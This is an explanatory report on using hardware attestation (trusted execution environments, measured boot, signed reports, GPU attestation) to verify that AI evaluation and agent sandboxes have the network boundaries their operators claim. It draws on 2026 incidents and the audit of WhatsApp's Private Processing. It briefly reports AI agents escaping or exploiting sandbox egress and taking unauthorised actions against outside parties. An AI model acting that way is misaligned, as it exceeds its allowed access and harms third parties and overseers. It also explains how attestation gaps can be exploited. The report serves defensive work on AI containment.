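# Hardware attestation for verifying the network boundaries of AI evaluation and deployment environments

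## What a network boundary claim says and who needs proof of it

In hardware attestation, a computer's chip signs a record of the software the computer started, so that someone elsewhere can check what it is running without taking its owner's word for it. This interests people who work on AI safety because AI developers and evaluators say they run models in environments with no internet access, or with access to only a few approved services, and the outsiders who rely on these claims have few ways to test them. How much a chip's signature can help depends on what the developer or evaluator claims and who needs to believe it.

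### Why AI sandboxes restrict the network

Engineers call such an environment a sandbox. In computer security the word means a place to run an untrusted program with restricted permissions; AI researchers also use it for simulators and supervised trials. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose a definition wide enough for all of these: a controlled and instrumented environment for testing AI systems under bounded risk, with explicit means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. They write a sandbox as a tuple,

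S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R),

in which U is the system under test, E the model of its surroundings, B the boundary, C the inputs that the experimenter can vary, M the monitoring, I the means of intervening, A the preserved evidence and R the residual risk. The evidence in A means something only relative to the boundary B. A model that passes an exam while sealed off has shown a skill. The same score from a model with a search engine may show only that it found the answers.

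AI agents are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. An agent's sandbox is usually of the kind described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026): an isolated virtual computer in the cloud that executes the actions the model requests. The most obvious reason to restrict the sandbox's network is containment. To learn how well a model can attack computer systems, a developer switches off the filters that would normally block the attempt, as OpenAI did for the cybersecurity tests covered in its August 2026 technical report. The sandbox is then almost all that separates the model from other people's computers. *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026), from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, warns testers against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards in such work.

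A second motive for restricting network access, unrelated to dangerous models, is to keep tests valid. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers a US research programme on hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in AI models. Research teams submitted detection software, and the US standards agency NIST ran it on test data the teams had never seen. NIST ran each submission in a virtual machine without network access so that the code could not fetch local or internet data. Network restrictions also protect secrets. Egress, meaning traffic that leaves an environment, can carry away model weights, unpublished research or customer data, all of which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists among the information-security risks at AI companies.

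Complete disconnection is often impractical. An agent that writes software needs to install packages, and most are hosted on public servers. Operators therefore use an allowlist, a list of the destinations that a workload (the agent and whatever programs it runs) may reach, and block everything else. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave its agents containers with a command shell, Python, a browser and a package installer, and controlled the network separately from the container. Some workloads were meant to run with no internet access; others could install packages from an internal server or read web pages through a centrally controlled cache.

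Some operators do not claim that their sandboxes are offline, so a reader cannot infer the network policy from the word "sandbox" unless the operator states it. The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately enabled internet access in a cyber exercise of 122 runs with seven models, because a human attacker would have it. After agents in a few runs took action against real people, the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reported in October that the institute had tightened controls on internet access and resumed most evaluation work.

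The same issue arises when companies deploy agents in ordinary business. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends isolating deployed agents and strictly controlling how they interact with other systems. Joint guidance from several governments, as reported by Cybersecurity Dive, lists network egress, system resets and the deletion of critical records among the actions that a human should approve. In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published key practices for training and evaluation. According to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies call for strict allowlists routed through a monitored gateway, and for controls designed with the expectation that agents will frequently find misconfigurations and vulnerabilities.

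### A claim about routes

A workload's network boundary is the limit on which systems it can reach, directly or through other systems. A network gateway is a component that enforces the network policy and that all permitted traffic must pass through. A boundary claim is the claim that the workload has no route to an outside system except through the gateways the operator has named.

A network boundary claim can be stated exactly with a diagram in which each system is a point and an arrow runs from x to y wherever x can get data to y. The claim is that every path of arrows from the workload to any outside system passes through a named gateway. "No internet access" is the special case in which there are no gateways and no such path exists. Where there are gateways, the operator must also state what each one lets through.

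A network boundary claim covers all routes, so one overlooked route makes it false. The claim is also about what could happen, so a log without any outside traffic is not enough to prove it. Such a log shows only that nobody used a route, and an unused route may still exist.

Suppose a firewall lets an agent's machine contact only one other computer, a package mirror that keeps local copies of public software packages. The agent then has no direct path to the internet. But the mirror has an internet connection, which it uses to download the packages. The chain from agent to mirror to internet is called a transitive path, meaning an indirect route out of an environment through a service that the workload is allowed to reach.

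The two arrows in that chain mean that only the mirror's own software prevents it from forwarding whatever the agent sends. An operator who says this environment has no internet access has left out the mirror. Naming the mirror as a gateway is correct, but it gives the operator a new burden, because the boundary now depends on the mirror fetching packages from the listed registries and nothing else. If somebody finds a request that makes the mirror fetch an arbitrary address, the agent can reach the internet even though no firewall rule has changed.

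Network boundaries failed in two ways in 2026. Some were never as stated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models told they had no internet access did have it, because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner Irregular had noticed. Other boundaries failed through unknown flaws, such as the one OpenAI's agents exploited in a package service. The cryptographer Green points out in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that this service was the agents' only permitted egress. A careful check of the network would have caught a misconfiguration but would probably have missed the flaw in the package service.

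### Who makes the claim and who relies on it

The operator runs the environment and makes the claim about its boundary. It can read the firewall rules, logs and software images, and it can try to break out of its own sandbox. It can still be wrong, as the misconfigured evaluations show. An operator may also have reasons to present its environment as better isolated than it is, and an outsider usually cannot tell an honest mistake from a deliberate misrepresentation.

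The model developer is often also the operator. But when it sends a model to an outside evaluator for testing, the evaluator runs the machines and the developer sees only what the evaluator passes on. Although transcripts of the runs can be very informative, they record only what the model did, so they don't reveal a network route that the model never tried.

An outside evaluator may work in either position. When it uses its own infrastructure, it is the operator and has an operator's view, but on a developer's premises it sees what the developer lets it see. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a case of the latter from the summer of 2026. METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The researchers worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building, and could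 read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI has since widened this kind of access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors for a first phase, with access to model checkpoints, source code, monitoring systems and technical documentation, depending on the evaluation. But an evaluator who has read a firewall's source code still does not know whether the relevant machines are running that code or a slightly different version. Attestation is meant to let the evaluator check this.

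Auditors judge the claim on behalf of others, so they must be independent of the party that makes it. They can ask for documents, interview staff and inspect the configuration on the day of a visit, but they must mostly trust the party about its configuration on other days. *Frontier AI Auditing* sketches a "high-tech pathway" to stronger assurance, in which new technical infrastructure would let parties share information securely and reduce how much any one of them must be trusted. Hardware attestation would fit this pathway.

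A customer who has bought an evaluation or uses a deployed agent typically has a contract and a results document. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a contractual statement that "the environment is isolated" is a poor substitute for evidence, because the buyer most needs the evidence when the statement proves wrong. It recommends that the evaluator instead supply a dated record of every run, including the version of the environment and the network policy in effect. Such a record would be useful when a defect surfaces months later. But the evaluator writes the record, so a customer who doubts the evaluator gains little from it unless something outside the evaluator's control confirms its contents.

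Organisations that an escaped agent might reach also need proof, though they have no contract with anyone involved. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security executive counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of these actions reached an outside party.

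Such outsiders can learn little about a sandbox. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder tried to grade OpenAI's sandbox from public disclosures, but he lacked the facts for most layers. He used the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, which scores each layer of a sandbox from 0, for no enforcement, to 4, where the protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox. He gave the network boundary a 2, which means that the confined program cannot bypass the control from inside but the operator could reconfigure it. His grades are guesses from the outside, and he sells software in this market. Even so, if an operator can change a control at will, an outsider needs to know how the operator had set it during the run in question.

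### What the hardware contributes

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer whose memory and execution the hardware protects from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that hosts virtual machines). The processor encrypts the protected memory, so an administrator who copies it gets scrambled data. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a TEE also shuts out the hardware's owner, which matters here because the operator often owns the hardware.

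A confidential virtual machine (VM) runs entirely inside a TEE, which protects it from the host that runs it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole VMs, whereas Intel's older SGX protects a single process. A confidential VM can run an operating system with its own firewall rules, so it could hold an agent's sandbox or a network gateway.

Attestation is how a protected machine proves to a remote party what software it has loaded. The hardware takes a cryptographic hash of the software, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that the chip's maker has certified. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that a relying party, the party that acts on the result, can verify what is running, and on which platform, without trusting any software above the hardware.

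With hardware attestation, a relying party that distrusts the operator has to trust Intel or AMD instead. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence depends on the particular TEE, how current the list of approved measurements is, and confidence in the chip maker's attestation service.

AI accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, have begun to include TEEs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the one on Nvidia's H100 as currently the most relevant for AI governance, but says accelerator TEEs still need research and development before they are good enough for governance use. For network boundaries, ordinary processors deserve at least as much attention, because firewalls and gateways usually run on them.

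### Four questions inside one claim

A boundary claim is about routes, so supporting it with a signed measurement, which is evidence about software, requires answering four separate questions. Singh and colleagues propose that, in cases like this, a claim can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. The package mirror shows how each question can have a bad answer even when the others have good ones.

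1. Is the approved software running? The operator may have shown the auditor one version of the mirror and started another, by accident or otherwise. Attestation bears most directly on this question.

2. Does the software's configuration enforce the stated policy? The approved mirror could be running with a settings file that lets it fetch from any address. If the measurement leaves that file out, the signature is valid for the strict setting and the loose one alike.

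3. Are there routes that the software does not control? The agent's machine might have a second network connection, or access to some other internal service with an internet link of its own. The mirror's measurement contains no information about either.

4. Can the software be broken? The approved mirror may have the right settings and sit on the only route out, and still contain a flaw that makes it forward a cleverly built request. Its measurement would be the same before and after somebody discovered the flaw.

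## How an attestation report is made and checked

A verifier checks whether a remote machine is running approved software by comparing the hash the machine recorded as it loaded the software with a hash computed in advance from the approved version. The comparison is trivial, and nearly all of the attestation process is designed to stop the operator from tampering with the recorded hash and to give outsiders a reason to accept the precomputed one.

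### The parties to an attestation

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has a common vocabulary for attestation, set out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023). The attester is the machine whose software is in question. It produces evidence, which here means an attestation report. A verifier judges the evidence and gives its result to the relying party.

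Suppose an operator runs a network gateway in a confidential VM and wants to convince an outside evaluator of this. The VM is the attester, and the evaluator is the relying party. The evaluator can also act as the verifier by running the checking program itself, or it can leave that role to a service. The verifier relies on an endorser, normally the chip maker, to vouch that the hardware measures and signs correctly, and on a reference value provider to supply the hashes that approved software should produce.

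One party may hold several roles, but having the operator as the only source of reference values defeats the purpose of attestation. A match then shows only that the machine runs software on the operator's own list, and outsiders still don't know what that software does.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for the verifier's result to reach the relying party. In the passport model, the attester obtains a result once and shows it to any number of relying parties. This suits a company with thousands of customers, but the result can become outdated. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier that it trusts. An evaluator who doubts the operator will usually prefer the background-check model.

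### Measured boot and the extend operation

When a processor powers on, it first runs code from read-only memory inside the chip. That code loads the firmware, which sets up the memory and devices. The firmware loads a bootloader, which finds the operating system's kernel, and applications such as a gateway program start last (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*).

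In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and stores the hash before handing over control. A machine with only measured boot will still start malicious software, but it records the software's hash first. Secure boot, a separate feature that many machines also have, blocks any stage that lacks a valid signature.

The stage before the bootloader measures it and stores the measurement where the bootloader cannot alter it, because a bootloader that measured itself could report a false value. No earlier stage exists to measure the first one, so the verifier has to trust the maker's claims about it. Engineers call this first stage a root of trust. In a confidential VM, the chain starts later than on a bare machine. The TEE hashes the VM's initial contents, typically its virtual firmware, and that firmware measures what it loads next.

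A computer may load hundreds of items at startup, and security chips have little storage. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in most servers and laptops, solves this with a handful of Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value into a PCR. It can only extend the register, which means asking the TPM to perform one operation:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(component))

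Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, R is the register's value and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The new value is the hash of the old value joined to the hash of the next component. Because the hash cannot be reversed, nobody can remove a measurement once it is recorded, as Arthur and Challener note in *Platform Configuration Registers*. If a malicious kernel starts, the bootloader has already extended the register with that kernel's hash. The kernel can add further measurements but cannot get back to the value a legitimate kernel would have produced.

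### A kernel, a gateway and a three-line allowlist

Suppose the gateway's allowlist is this file, in which each line gives a machine and a port number:

```
package-mirror   443
time-server      123
results-store    443
```

A SHA-256 hash has 64 hexadecimal digits, too many to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy hash. Extending the register means joining its two-digit value to the component's two-digit hash, dividing the resulting four-digit number by 97 and keeping the remainder. This would be useless for security, since anybody could reverse it, but it records components in the same way. In this example, the kernel hashes to 41, the gateway program to 17 and the allowlist to 58. The register starts at 00.

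| Component | Old value | Component's hash | Joined | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 00 | 41 | 0041 | 41 |
| Gateway program | 41 | 17 | 4117 | 43 |
| Allowlist | 43 | 58 | 4358 | 90 |

The verifier's reference value is therefore 90. Suppose somebody at the operator changes the first line of the allowlist to `any-host 443`, and the file's hash becomes 23. The first two steps give the same results as before, but the last one joins 43 to 23, and 4323 leaves a remainder of 55 instead of 90.

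The register holds 55 instead of the expected 90, so something differs. With a real hash function, the verifier cannot work backwards from that value to the cause. A different gateway program or a harmless security update to the kernel would also have produced a mismatch. The verifier could test guesses, but only by hashing the exact bytes of each candidate.

To locate the difference, the verifier needs the event log, which lists everything the machine measured, in order. The log in this example reads 41, 17, 23. The verifier repeats the extend operations on these values and gets 55, which matches the register. It can then compare each entry with its reference value and see that only the third differs. To learn which line changed, it must still request the file. It can hash the file to check that the operator sent the right one.

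The log does not need its own signature. If the operator falsifies it to read 41, 17, 58, the verifier calculates 90, which does not match the 55 in the signed register.

Real logs are much longer. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* reproduces one from an ordinary Ubuntu machine, where 136 events went into the registers. The allowlist appears in a log only if some component measures it before use. That depends on how the operator builds the system, which the next section covers.

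### The signed report

A register value reported by the operator proves nothing unless the hardware has signed it. Besides the measurements, the signed report typically contains the chip's firmware versions, whether debugging is on, and a short field that the VM can fill with any data. Intel's version of this field holds 64 bytes.

The verifier uses that space for a nonce, a new random number that it picks for each check. The nonce shows that the hardware signed the report after the verifier chose the number, so an operator can't save a good report, change the allowlist and present the old report for months. Birkholz and colleagues caution that the measurements may be much older than the signature. For example, a report signed today can contain hashes that the machine took when it started months ago.

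The free space can also identify the machine at the other end of a connection. Otherwise, an operator with two gateways, one honest and one altered, could pass every challenge to the honest one while sending the agent's traffic through the other. *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, by Edgeless Systems, describes how the company's software guards against this by filling the space with a hash of the nonce and the VM's public key for encrypted connections. If a verifier then connects using this key, the machine that answers must hold the matching private key, which an honest VM never releases.

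To trust the signature, the verifier needs evidence that a real chip made it. On AMD processors, a security processor inside the chip derives the signing key from a secret unique to that chip and from the version numbers of its firmware, so a machine reporting different firmware versions signs with a different key. AMD issues a certificate for the signing key. The verifier checks this certificate against an intermediate AMD certificate, and checks the intermediate certificate against AMD's root certificate, which it already has.

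Cloud companies can use a second type of signing key. According to *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, the host loads this key from an AMD service instead of deriving it from the chip's own secret. The IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft profile for AMD reports, associates this type with an identifier for the cloud provider and the chip-derived type with an identifier for the chip. An evaluator who wants to tie a report to a particular server should therefore check which type of key signed it.

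Intel's TDX requires an extra step because a report made inside a TDX virtual machine can be verified only on the same computer. The VM passes the report to the quoting enclave, a small protected program outside the VM, which checks it and signs a version that outsiders can verify. Intel certifies the signing key through its own service. For any of these makers, the verifier should also check for revoked certificates in the chain. Somebody who extracts a signing key from a chip can forge reports that pass all these checks, and a later section covers such attacks.

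The verifier then compares the reported measurements with reference values. Besides an exact match, Birkholz and colleagues allow it to accept any member of a set, such as the last two approved kernels, or a number within a range, such as any firmware version above a minimum. The reference values often come from several suppliers. TianoCore's *Understanding the Trusted Boot Chain Implementation* describes an arrangement in which a computer's manufacturer publishes a manifest for its firmware, and the verifier compares it with both the event log and the PCRs. The manufacturer cannot supply a hash for the operator's allowlist, so somebody has to compute it from the operator's stated policy.

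### What each kind of hardware measures

Products that all advertise "attestation" put quite different things into their reports.

| Hardware | What the report covers | Who stands behind the key | What the report leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host with a TPM | Firmware, bootloader, kernel and anything later software extends into the PCRs | TPM maker | Any guarantee that an administrator cannot read or change memory afterwards |
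| AMD SEV-SNP | One hash of the VM at launch | AMD | Files the VM loads later, unless the launch image fixes their hashes |
| Intel TDX | The TDX module, the VM's initial contents and four extendable registers | Intel | Anything the VM's own software does not extend |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The packaged enclave image | Amazon | Programs on the host that relay the enclave's traffic |
| NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode | GPU firmware and hardware settings | NVIDIA | The GPU driver and everything else on the CPU side |

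A TPM stores hashes that other components compute, so a verifier has to trust the firmware that takes the first measurement as well as the TPM itself. A TPM also does not protect running software from the machine's administrator, which is a serious weakness if the administrator works for the party making the claim.

A single SEV-SNP launch measurement can cover many components if the builder plans for it. Secret Network's *AMD SEV-SNP attestation report key fields*, the documentation for a confidential VM product, lists firmware, the kernel, the kernel's start-up options, file systems and the file that specifies which containers to run as parts of its measurement. A gateway built this way could include its allowlist in the same hash. If the operator wants to load the allowlist after startup, TDX is more convenient, because it has four runtime registers that work like PCRs and that the VM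 can extend while running.

Amazon's Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines that don't use AMD's or Intel's confidential VM technology. A developer builds an ordinary container image, converts it to Amazon's enclave format and obtains its measurements, which the running enclave later presents in a signed document. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) stresses that the cloud provider has to guarantee that the signing key is safe and the measurements are right. Because Amazon is the cloud provider and also designs the hardware, a relying party can't use a separate chip maker as a check on the cloud company.

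### Joining the CPU's report to the GPU's

A gateway can run on an ordinary processor, so its attestation need not involve a GPU. But an evaluator who wants to know what was loaded on the machine that runs the model needs a report from that machine's processor, another from its GPU, and some reason to believe that the two chips are in the same machine.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the GPU's part in attestation. Software in the confidential VM sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce and its measurements, signed with a key it created during startup. A second key, which NVIDIA built into the device, certifies the first. The verifier checks the certificates, uses an NVIDIA service to check whether any have been revoked, and downloads NVIDIA's reference manifests for the driver and firmware versions named in the report. Every measurement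 must then match a value from the manifests.

None of this shows which VM is using the GPU. The IETF would call this computer a composite device, in which one part, the lead attester, must collect evidence from the others. Here, the lead attester is the confidential VM.

The security company CENSUS put such a scheme together on Google's cloud, using Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and published the results as *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). Intel offered a combined CPU and GPU check, but it did not work on Google's cloud at the time, so the company chained the two by hand:

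1. The client sends a nonce to a server program inside the VM.
2. The server creates a new key pair and a certificate, and obtains a CPU report whose free space contains the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
3. The client checks Intel's signature, the measurements, the nonce and the certificate's hash.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection and makes sure that the server presents the same certificate.
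5. Over this connection, the server confirms that the GPU is in confidential mode and not in developer mode, runs the GPU attestation and returns the result, which the client checks with NVIDIA's service.

The certificate links the two reports. Only the attested VM should hold the private key, so a GPU result that arrives over this connection came through the attested VM. The client still relies on the VM's software to query its own GPU and not one in another building, so the CPU measurements have to cover that software. Secret Network links the reports more directly by putting the nonce from the GPU's report into the free space of the CPU's report.

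The basic flows worked as expected, and CENSUS could predict some of the register values from a standard Ubuntu image before comparing them with the live report. However, the H100's report covers the firmware that the GPU runs but not the driver that loads it. A malicious driver could interfere with how the CPU and GPU set up their encryption, so the CPU side has to measure the driver.

Two of the CPU's own measurements were hard to interpret. One covers the VM's virtual firmware, for which Google supplied a checking tool but no source code. The other covers the TDX module, Intel's software for isolating the VMs. CENSUS found no official way to rebuild that module and confirm its hash, so a verifier had to trust the value. These findings come from early-access machines in April 2025, and the tools may have improved since.

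Another problem, which better tools alone would not fix, is that Intel's certification service can derive the private key that authenticates each machine. Intel could therefore sign an altered report, and the report's certificates would still look valid. CENSUS thinks this is unlikely. It worries more about clients that send the report to Intel's online checking service and accept the verdict without comparing it with the original report. These clients rely on a web service, while their operators believe they are relying on a chip. During its tests, CENSUS ran into an innocent bug that showed how this could go wrong.

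### From a hash back to source code

A measurement is a hash of the gateway's compiled program, which doesn't reveal what the program does. An auditor can read the gateway's source code, but needs a way to connect that code to the measurement.

The cleanest way to match a measurement to source code is a reproducible build. Two people who compile the same source ordinarily get slightly different files, because compilers and packaging tools insert timestamps, arrange files in varying order or differ in version. A single differing byte changes the hash. A reproducible build removes these variations, so the auditor can read the source, compile it, compute the measurement and compare it with the one in the signed report, without having to trust anyone's word about what the binary contains.

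Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the build usually has three stages (compiling the program, making a container image and packaging that image for the enclave) and that all of them must be reproducible. CENSUS showed that a reproducible build is possible when it rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from published source and got exactly the expected hash. It also found that reproducibility is easy to break. One build script reused an old container image if the machine already had one, which could change the output.

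If a build isn't reproducible, an auditor can compare the binary with the source using analysis tools, but this is slow and leaves more room for error. Alternatively, the service that compiles the program can sign a record stating that a particular version of the source, built with particular tools, produced a particular hash. This shifts trust from the operator to the build service, so it adds little if the operator owns the service. An attacker who controls the build can also add code that doesn't appear in the source, which is why Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the build environment as an extremely attractive target.

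Public transparency logs guard against an operator that keeps a clean version of its software for auditors and runs a second version on some of its machines. A log lists released versions and their hashes, and the publisher can add entries but cannot delete them unnoticed. The log's software arranges the entries in a tree of hashes, so one short value at the root depends on every entry. About 20 hashes are enough to prove that a given release is in a log of a million.

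Gloria Z describes AI services built on confidential VMs, from companies including Apple and Google, and argues that users' checks mean little unless the company also provides such logs or a way to audit the source. The log constrains the operator only if the verifier rejects every measurement that isn't in it. The operator could then still run a special version, but would have to publish its hash in the log, where anyone checking the log could ask about it.

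Network gateways are good candidates for attestation. A gateway is a small program by the standards of AI infrastructure and contains no model weights, so an operator reveals much less by publishing its source than by publishing the code that runs its models. The allowlist may be more sensitive because it names internal machines, but the operator can show it only to the auditor and publish just its hash.

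### What a valid report entitles the verifier to conclude

The relying party's work comes down to three checks in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*: the signature leads back to the chip maker, the measurement matches a trusted reference value and the nonce is fresh. Suppose the example gateway passes all three, its event log agrees with the signed register, and the evaluator computed the reference values from a build it repeated itself. Provided that the chip maker is honest and nobody has broken the hardware, the evaluator may conclude that:

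- a genuine chip, with the firmware versions given in the report, launched a protected VM;
- that VM's startup sequence loaded this kernel, this gateway program and this three-line allowlist, in this order;
- the hardware signed the report after the evaluator chose the nonce;
- the machine now answering the evaluator's connection is that VM, if the report also contains the connection's key.

These conclusions cover only what the VM loaded. Schambach and colleagues warn that an administrator of Kubernetes, the software that many clouds use to manage workloads, can enter a correctly attested confidential VM with a single command and act there with full privileges. A correct measurement also does not prevent data from leaving. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs an AI assistant in a Nitro Enclave and confirms that it is the image the user built. The assistant still sends every prompt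 to Anthropic's servers, because the image contains code to do so. A gateway is designed to send traffic out, so an evaluator with a valid report still has to read the code and the allowlist to know what they let through.

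## What must be measured, and how long the measurement stays true

The operator of an attested gateway may still be able to change what the gateway lets through, by altering an input that the measurement leaves out or by changing a setting after startup. A verifier therefore has to know what the gateway's builder chose to measure and what could have changed since startup.

### What decides a machine's network access

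Builders differ in how much they include in a confidential VM's launch measurement. The table assumes a common arrangement, in which the measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a small initial file system that the kernel unpacks into memory. "Measured image" means these parts plus any disk whose hash they contain.

| Item | What it decides | Does the launch measurement cover it? |
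|---|---|---|
| Kernel | How the machine handles every packet | Yes, except for modules it later loads from an unmeasured disk |
| Firewall rules | Which connections may pass | Only a rules file in the measured image, never the live rules in memory |
| Routing table | Where the machine sends each packet next | Usually not, because machines often receive their routes from the network |
| Name-resolution settings | Which numeric address a name stands for | Only if the measured image fixes them |
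| Proxy configuration | Which intermediary carries a program's web requests | Only if the measured image fixes it |
| Attached network devices | Which networks the machine can touch | No, because the host attaches them |
| Environment variables | Many details of how programs behave, including their proxy | Only if the measured image sets them |
| Start-up arguments | Which options and policy files a program uses | Yes for the kernel; for other programs, only if the measured image fixes them |
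| Policy fetched after boot | The allowlist actually in force | No |

One unmeasured item can undo the effect of a measured one. The example gateway's allowlist permits connections to `package-mirror` on port 443. To connect, the gateway must turn that name into a numeric address, and a Linux machine normally looks first in the file `/etc/hosts`. If the host supplies that file, the operator can add a line that maps `package-mirror` to the address of a computer on the internet. The hashes of the kernel, gateway program and allowlist do not change, and the register still holds 90, but the agent's traffic now leaves the environment.

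The builder could prevent this by measuring the hosts file or by using numeric addresses in the allowlist. The gateway could also require a certificate that only the real mirror has. The gateway would have to check the certificate itself, because an agent exploiting the false address could skip the check.

The builder cannot hash in advance the network devices that the host will attach. Instead, a program in the measured image can count the devices at start-up and halt if it finds an unexpected one. This check doesn't show what the expected device is connected to.

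Gloria Z thinks attestation is perhaps most likely to fail through gaps in coverage, because an adversary can exploit them without breaking any cryptography.

### The audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta built Private Processing so that AI models could summarise WhatsApp users' messages for them without Meta being able to read the messages. Its builders had to keep data from leaving a protected VM when the people running the host might be the attackers, a problem similar to securing an agent sandbox. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a review that six consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits carried out for Meta in February 2025, before the launch. The consultants had the source code and access to the running machines.

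A user's phone sends its encrypted request through a relay run by Fastly, which hides the phone's network address from Meta. The request goes to an orchestrator, a confidential VM on an AMD processor. The orchestrator passes the messages to a second VM, which runs the summarising model, and has a third VM check the result. The second and third VMs use Nvidia H100 GPUs. Before the phone sends any messages, it checks the orchestrator's attestation report and requires proof that the measurement appears in a public log maintained by Cloudflare. The orchestrator makes the same checks on the other two VMs.

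The host also gave each VM a virtual disk containing configuration files, certificates and log proofs, and no measurement covered this disk. One of its files set environment variables for a start-up service. On Linux, the variable `LD_PRELOAD` makes a program load an extra library before it does anything else. A Meta engineer with access to the host could have put malicious code on the disk under the name of a log proof and pointed `LD_PRELOAD` at it. The code would have run with full privileges as the VM started, and the VM would still have passed attestation.

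Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables in that file. Their values can have at most 50 characters, which must be letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. Because slashes are not allowed, a value cannot give the path to a file.

The same disk supplied `/etc/hosts` and the clock synchronisation settings. A false hosts entry would probably have done little harm in Private Processing, because its VMs require attestation from one another and a substitute machine should fail the check. A gateway that forwards traffic to ordinary servers lacks this protection.

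Another vulnerability involved ACPI tables, which a host gives a VM at start-up to describe its hardware. These tables can contain small programs that the kernel runs. The auditors wrote a table for a fake device whose set-up routine stored a number at a memory location they had chosen in the VM, and confirmed that the number appeared there. The launch measurement did not change because it did not cover the tables. An attacker who can write to a VM's memory could target its firewall rules as well as its users' messages. Meta switched to a bootloader that checks the host's table against an expected hash, and the launch measurement now includes that hash.

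According to heise online's *Writing Help*, NCC Group (2025), a security company that reviewed the same system, found unnecessary network interfaces in the protected VMs. A compromised host could have used them to carry data out. This is the published finding closest to a broken network boundary, and an auditor who only compared hashes would have had no reason to notice it.

Measuring or checking an input helps only if the machine acts on the result. One service in the VMs compared model files with their log proofs before the main service started. When Hess and colleagues altered a file, the checking service printed an error and failed, but the main service started anyway. The configuration ran the checking service first but didn't make the main service depend on it. Meta added the dependency, and a new test confirmed that a failed check now stops the main service from starting. A gateway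 could easily have the same fault. If a Linux machine fails to load its firewall rules, it will normally let all traffic through, and its measurement will still be correct because the rules file is the approved one.

The VMs also switched on their GPUs' confidential mode but never requested attestation from the GPUs, so a malicious device could have posed as a GPU and recorded the data. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) says that each VM now checks its GPU's attestation report during start-up and shuts down if the check fails.

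Meta left one measurement flaw unresolved. To hash a folder of private files, such as prompts, the system hashed the contents of each file and then hashed the results together in order of filename, without including the filenames themselves. Suppose a gateway did this with a file `allow.txt`, which lists permitted machines, and a file `deny.txt`, which lists forbidden ones. Somebody could rename the first file `aaa.txt` and the second `allow.txt`. The contents would stay in the same order and produce the same hash, but the gateway would now permit exactly the forbidden machines. Meta replied that its private files contain no code that could run in the VM. That reply would not cover a gateway, because changing the data in a policy file is enough to change which machines it permits.

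The audit produced 28 findings, eight of high severity. Before launch, Meta resolved 16 and partly resolved four. It left the other eight, all low-severity or informational, unresolved. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) advises builders to measure everything a TEE loads or treat it as potentially hostile. It adds that Meta would have found many of the flaws by testing its VMs with malicious inputs and misbehaving components.

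One audit cannot show how common such gaps are, and the auditors examined a system still under development. But Meta had designed the system around attestation and could afford expert engineers, yet it still failed to measure several inputs. Trail of Bits expects other TEE deployments to repeat these mistakes. An evaluator should therefore ask any operator to list the inputs that the measurement leaves out.

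### Committing to a configuration file

An operator could avoid most of these gaps by building every setting into the measured image. Each change to the allowlist would then require a new image, and auditors would have to work out whether anything else had changed. Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in confidential VMs, keeps the settings in a separate file but ties that file to the measurement.

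In the design Gloria Z describes, the kernel's start-up options contain a commitment to the configuration file, typically a hash. The launch measurement covers these options, so it also fixes the file's contents. A boot program in the initial file system runs before the main software. It enforces the file's requirements, obtains attestations from attached devices such as GPUs, and appends the results to the report that the hardware signs.

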